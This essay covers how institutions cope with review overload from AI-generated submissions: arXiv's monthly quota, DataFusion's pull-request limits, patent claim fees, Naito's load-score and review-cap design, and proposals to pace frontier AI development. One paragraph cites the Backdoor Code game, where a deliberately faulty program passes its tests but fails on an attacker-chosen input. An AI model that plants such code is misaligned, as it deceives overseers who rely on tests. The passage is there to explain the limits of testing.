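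Getting the statement to be proved right is a much bigger problem in software. Suppose a company asks for a proof that a program sorts a list of customers, and defines success as "the output is in alphabetical order". A program that deletes every customer passes, because an empty list is in order. The company also has to require that the output contain the same customers as the input. For a whole banking system, the list of requirements could run to thousands of pages, and people would have to review the requirements instead of the code.

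If each new program comes with its own requirements, this work grows with output too. Proof checking saves the most human time when a short statement covers a lot of work, or when many programs share the same requirements. Gholinejad similarly proposes that people approve the recorded decisions and agreements a project relies on, while software checks every change against them. This works only while the records are up to date, and Gholinejad hasn't measured the system built to do this.

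Ordinary software tests take less work than proofs but cover only the cases someone thought to try. In the Backdoor Code game, a faulty program had to pass all of its original tests and still produce a wrong answer for an input the attacker had chosen. Tests can therefore catch many accidental mistakes but still miss a deliberate one.

Most AI output has no complete mechanical test because nobody can write down exactly what would make it correct. Software can compare the balance in a bank's letter with the customer's account, but it can't prove that the bank treated the customer fairly. A proof can't establish that a medical report matches the patient's actual condition, or that a research question was worth asking.

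An office can still use software to check the balances, dates and account numbers in each letter. If that cuts a reviewer's time per letter from 30 minutes to 15, the same staff can review twice as many letters. Their remaining work is harder on average, because it consists of the judgments the software couldn't make.

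## Limiting how much enters review

AI reviewers and mechanical checks reduce the human time each item needs, but rising volume can cancel out the saving. An organisation can also set an *intake limit*, a rule or price that restricts how much material enters review. An intake limit reduces what people send, unlike the National Vulnerability Database's decision to analyse fewer of the flaws it received. A limit that also slows the growth of the load can postpone saturation for longer than a single round of hiring.

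### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Volunteer moderators check papers before the preprint server arXiv publishes them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category have grown more than sixfold since 2024.

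arXiv tried narrower rules first, which Gault (2026) lists. In late 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. Submissions kept rising.

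Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers in progress. A rejected paper still counts, because moderators have spent time on it. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day. One month is too short to judge the limit, and submissions might have risen further without it.

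Even a per-person limit that works can reduce the total only once. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper a month and 1,000 people submit ten each. A monthly limit of two papers each cuts the total from 40,000 to 32,000. arXiv's submissions have doubled in two years, which is growth of 41% a year. If the number of submitters grows at that rate, the total is back at 40,000 after eight months.

Prolific authors can also get around the limit, because it applies to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors take turns submitting. In telescoper's example, someone with ten papers needs only four co-authors with unused quotas.

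Review delays may be a better measure of the limit's success than total submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. If the limit works, those delays should get shorter even if submissions keep rising. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

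### DataFusion's changes

Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in summer 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes how the project responded. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month had more than tripled since June, and one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb had always felt that anyone who took the trouble to contribute deserved a proper review, but could no longer give one to everyone.

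The project now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time. It declines pull requests from unsupervised AI agents, and it closes requests more readily when a prolific author ignores review comments or pastes in an agent's reply. It runs its automatic tests on contributors' own computing allowances instead of the project's.

Unlike a monthly quota, a limit on open requests adjusts to the reviewers' pace. A contributor with three open requests can't add a fourth until somebody deals with one, so new requests slow down when reviewers do. But the limit applies to each person, so 167 contributors with three requests each can fill a queue of 500. With so many newcomers arriving, the number of open requests was still climbing on 1 December, although it might have climbed faster without the changes.

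The change to testing had a much clearer effect. On the worst days, tests used to take more than seven hours to start, and they now run in minutes. This reduced the load on the project's computers but not its reviewers' workload.

Lamb also sends more work back to its authors. One change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 after several revisions, which made it much easier to check. Sending work back still takes a reviewer's time, because someone has to read the first version closely enough to say what is wrong with it.

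### Closing the channel

Some projects go further and consider pull requests only from people they already trust. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes all others, according to *The Final Bottleneck*. The essay contrasts Pi with OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Many of those can never be merged because the program has changed too much since they were written.

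Automatic rejection can keep almost any volume of submissions away from reviewers, but it also shuts out people who might have become reviewers. Lamb thinks answering newcomers' contributions helped DataFusion build a strong community. A project that rejects unknown contributors therefore needs some other way for them to earn trust, such as discussing a problem with the maintainers before writing code.

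A channel can also stop accepting submissions on one topic. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. It made exceptions for some empirical research. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, encourage those authors to submit elsewhere and give the server time to write a policy. Authors who submit elsewhere may add to another server's queue.

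Organisations that pay for submissions can stop paying. The curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because rewards for reporting genuine security flaws also attracted careless reports. Anyone can still report a flaw, but skilled researchers are no longer paid for doing so.

### Patent fees and a failed claim limit

Patent offices have charged for complexity for years. An application contains numbered claims that define what the inventor wants to protect, and each claim takes an examiner time. Naito lists the current charges. The European Patent Office charges for every claim after the fifteenth and every page after the thirty-fifth, and the US patent office charges for every claim after the twentieth. In Japan, examination costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim, so an application with 50 claims costs less than twice as much to examine as one with ten.

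Applicants respond to these fees. After the European office introduced its fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Applications have grown longer for two decades where an office charges for claims but hardly at all for length. Lawyers also advise clients to combine several claims into one. A drop in the number of claims doesn't show that examiners have less work, because some of it may have moved into longer or denser text.

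The US patent office tried a firmer limit in 2007. Its new rule would have limited each applicant to 25 claims, of which five could be independent (claims that don't build on another claim). Opponents sued, and a court blocked the rule before it took effect. The office withdrew it in 2009. The rule failed for legal reasons, so its failure doesn't show whether the limit would have reduced examiners' work. A public office may need new legislation to make the kind of change to submission rules that a private website can make overnight.

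### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Honest newcomers | Heavy users | People who evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota per person | Rarely reach it, but a rejection may use up part of it | Have to choose their best work | Use co-authors or extra accounts, or put more into each item |
| Identity check or endorsement | May know nobody who can endorse them | Pass once and carry on as before | Borrow or buy a real person's identity |
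| Fee | May be unable to afford it | Pay whenever an item is worth more than the fee | Move material into whatever is free |
| Waiting time | Lose time, which is hardest for people with disabilities or long journeys | Lose more time with every item | Hire people to wait |
| Proof of effort | Have to show work they would have done anyway | Struggle to do it for hundreds of items | Have an AI system produce the proof |
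| Closed channel | Can't get in | Can't get in unless they are already trusted | Build up trust first, or go elsewhere |

A quota needs an identity check, because otherwise one person can get around it by opening many accounts. The check alone doesn't limit how much a verified person can submit.

Automatic proofs of effort have a poor record. One early proposal would have made every sender's computer solve a small puzzle before sending an email. Naito cites work showing that this fails because a puzzle easy enough for ordinary senders is also easy for a spammer with more computing power. Software can also now pass many tests designed to keep it out. A person can still ask an author to explain their work, as Lamb does, but that uses the time the limit is supposed to save.

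### Naito's design

Naito's Flow-by-Flow design combines several of these instruments. Neither a person nor an AI judges a submission's quality before it enters the queue, because a person would use up reviewing time and an AI could make mistakes or give submitters a target to optimise against.

*A load score.* The office first estimates how much work a submission will cause from features that software can count, such as claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the median for past submissions, preferably from before AI use was widespread. If x₁, x₂ and so on are these ratios, the score is:

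S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

The weights w come from the office's own records of how long reviews took. Suppose a patent application has 30 claims, 60 pages and 10 references, and the medians are 15, 30 and 20. The ratios are 2, 2 and 0.5. The formula treats the 0.5 as 1, so an applicant can't make up for extra claims by cutting references. With all weights equal to 1, the score is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4.

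The score multiplies the ratios because some of the work grows that way. An examiner compares each claim with each cited document, so doubling the number of both quadruples the comparisons. But nobody has tested whether the score predicts review time. Naito recommends that an office check the score against its records and add the features instead of multiplying them if that fits better.

The office then caps the total time its reviewers spend each week, for example at 100 hours. It sets the cap below the workload at which errors start to rise, and checks it from time to time by planting errors for reviewers to find. Reviewers carry unfinished work over to the next week.

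If a submitter is within their quota and the submission's score is below a threshold, it goes straight into the queue. Otherwise, the submitter has to spend their own time to get it admitted. In Naito's illustration, they show identification at an office, wait, show it again and receive a code that admits one submission. The wait might be two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission with eight times the threshold score would take 16 hours, which the submitter could split into several sessions.

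The design makes submitters wait instead of charging them a fee, because a fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many other people. A company can pay people to wait, but every additional submission still requires another wait. If waiting costs $30 an hour, a two-hour wait would deter someone from sending thousands of speculative filings worth $50 each, but it wouldn't deter a submission worth $10,000. Deterring that submission would take a basic wait of more than 166 hours, even if its score were twice the threshold.

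Naito gives the example of waiting rooms only to show that such a route is possible, and doesn't recommend introducing them. They would be hard on people with disabilities and people who live far away, and many countries guarantee prompt intake of applications. Naito expects journals and private platforms to start with quotas and caps, which they can introduce without new laws.

### Why a cap protects depth but not waiting time

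Let K be the weekly cap, A the hours of work that enter the queue in a week, and Q the backlog in hours. The next week's backlog is:

Q + A − K, or zero if that is negative

Reviewers never work more than K hours and give every item the time it needs, so a rise in submissions doesn't force them to skim. But the cap doesn't reduce A. If the cap is 100 hours a week and 130 hours of new work arrive each week, the backlog grows by 30 hours a week. After a year it reaches 1,560 hours, and a new submission waits almost 16 weeks.

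To stop the wait from growing, the office can admit only 100 of the 130 hours, or 77%. If demand grows by 30% a year, that share falls to 59% after one year and 46% after two. The office must either let the queue grow or ration entry by price, quota or lottery.

Naito's argument for the cap is that it replaces hidden skimming with a visible queue, which people can complain about.

### Where the three years come from

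Naito compared the design with hiring alone in the simulations described earlier, where load exceeded capacity in year five in the median case. With a quota and the load score, this happened in year eight. The design lasted longer in 91% of the simulations and did worse in 2%, with a median gain of three years. Besides the growth rates in those simulations, the result depends on three assumptions:

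- The quota lets the number of submissions double but no more.
- The score at first removes 50% to 95% of the load, and this effect fades over 5 to 50 years as submitters learn to get around it.
- Running the scheme takes money from hiring. Capacity grows each year by 2% to 8% of its starting level, instead of 10% to 20%.

The simulation results depend heavily on the assumption about the score, which has no evidence behind it because nobody has tried the design. If the score's effect fades within about six years, the design does better than hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulations. Naito acknowledges that submitters with AI tools might learn to beat the score within one or two years.

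The quota is a safer choice. If running it takes nothing from hiring, it never does worse than hiring alone. In fields where submissions grow by 50% to 100% a year, it gains a median of three years by itself. If the time per item doesn't grow, a quota keeps the load within capacity for the full 30 years of the simulation. But a quota encourages people to put more into each submission, which the model leaves out.

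Three extra years would be useful for developing better checks but wouldn't end the shortage. By year ten of the median simulation, half of demand exceeds capacity even with the full design, compared with 82% with hiring alone.

One objection to limits is that everyone has a right to use institutions such as patent offices and courts. Naito replies that a right to submit doesn't include a right to immediate review, provided the office records the filing date at once so that nobody loses a legal claim while they wait. This argument works better for patents than for lawsuits, where delay can itself cause harm and a quota would be very hard to justify. Overload also harms applicants whose cases get only a glance instead of a real review.

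### Pacing AI development

Some people in the AI industry want to apply a similar limit to developers by slowing the arrival of new models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

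The letter says that society may need to buy time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". It also warns that AI capabilities could grow beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. But it doesn't mention a shortage of reviewers or estimate how much oversight is needed, so it supports the general idea of oversight falling behind, not any particular measure of capacity.

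Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2016 paper on scalable oversight, gives a broader reason. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues for slowing progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

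*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a speed limit under which a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

A wait doesn't by itself give evaluators more hours for each model. If three testing teams receive three new models a month, each model gets an average of one team for one month, whether the law requires a wait of 30 days or 90. The longer wait helps if several models arrive in the same week, or if a worrying result needs a second look. But models get more testing overall only if they arrive less often or governments hire more testers.

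The proposed wait might slow the arrival of new models. If a developer produces a much stronger model every six months and the wait adds 60 to 90 days, the interval grows to eight or nine months, and the same testers have a third to a half more time for each model. The gain is smaller if the developer does other work during the wait. The proposal would do little for an office that checks letters or code, because people can keep producing more output with existing models.

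### Objections to pacing

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, for example because only large companies can afford to comply. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term to describe Amodei's November plan, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) instead objects that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

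Amodei says that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led to such accusations. A better reply is that the parts of the plan affect competition differently. Large companies can more easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators. A wait before using a much stronger model mainly slows companies whose models can already do AI research, including Anthropic. Governments could reduce the risk of capture by writing the rules themselves, giving the decisions to independent evaluators, and exempting small developers.

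Slower progress could postpone medical treatments and other benefits. Amodei takes this seriously, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that slower progress would still seem fast. A wait of two or three months is a small sacrifice if it prevents a disaster, but nobody has shown how likely it is to do that. The wait also recurs with each new model.

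A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, which is why the employees' letter asks for an international effort. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei proposes for everyone. Countries that slow down may also fall behind if others don't join.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.
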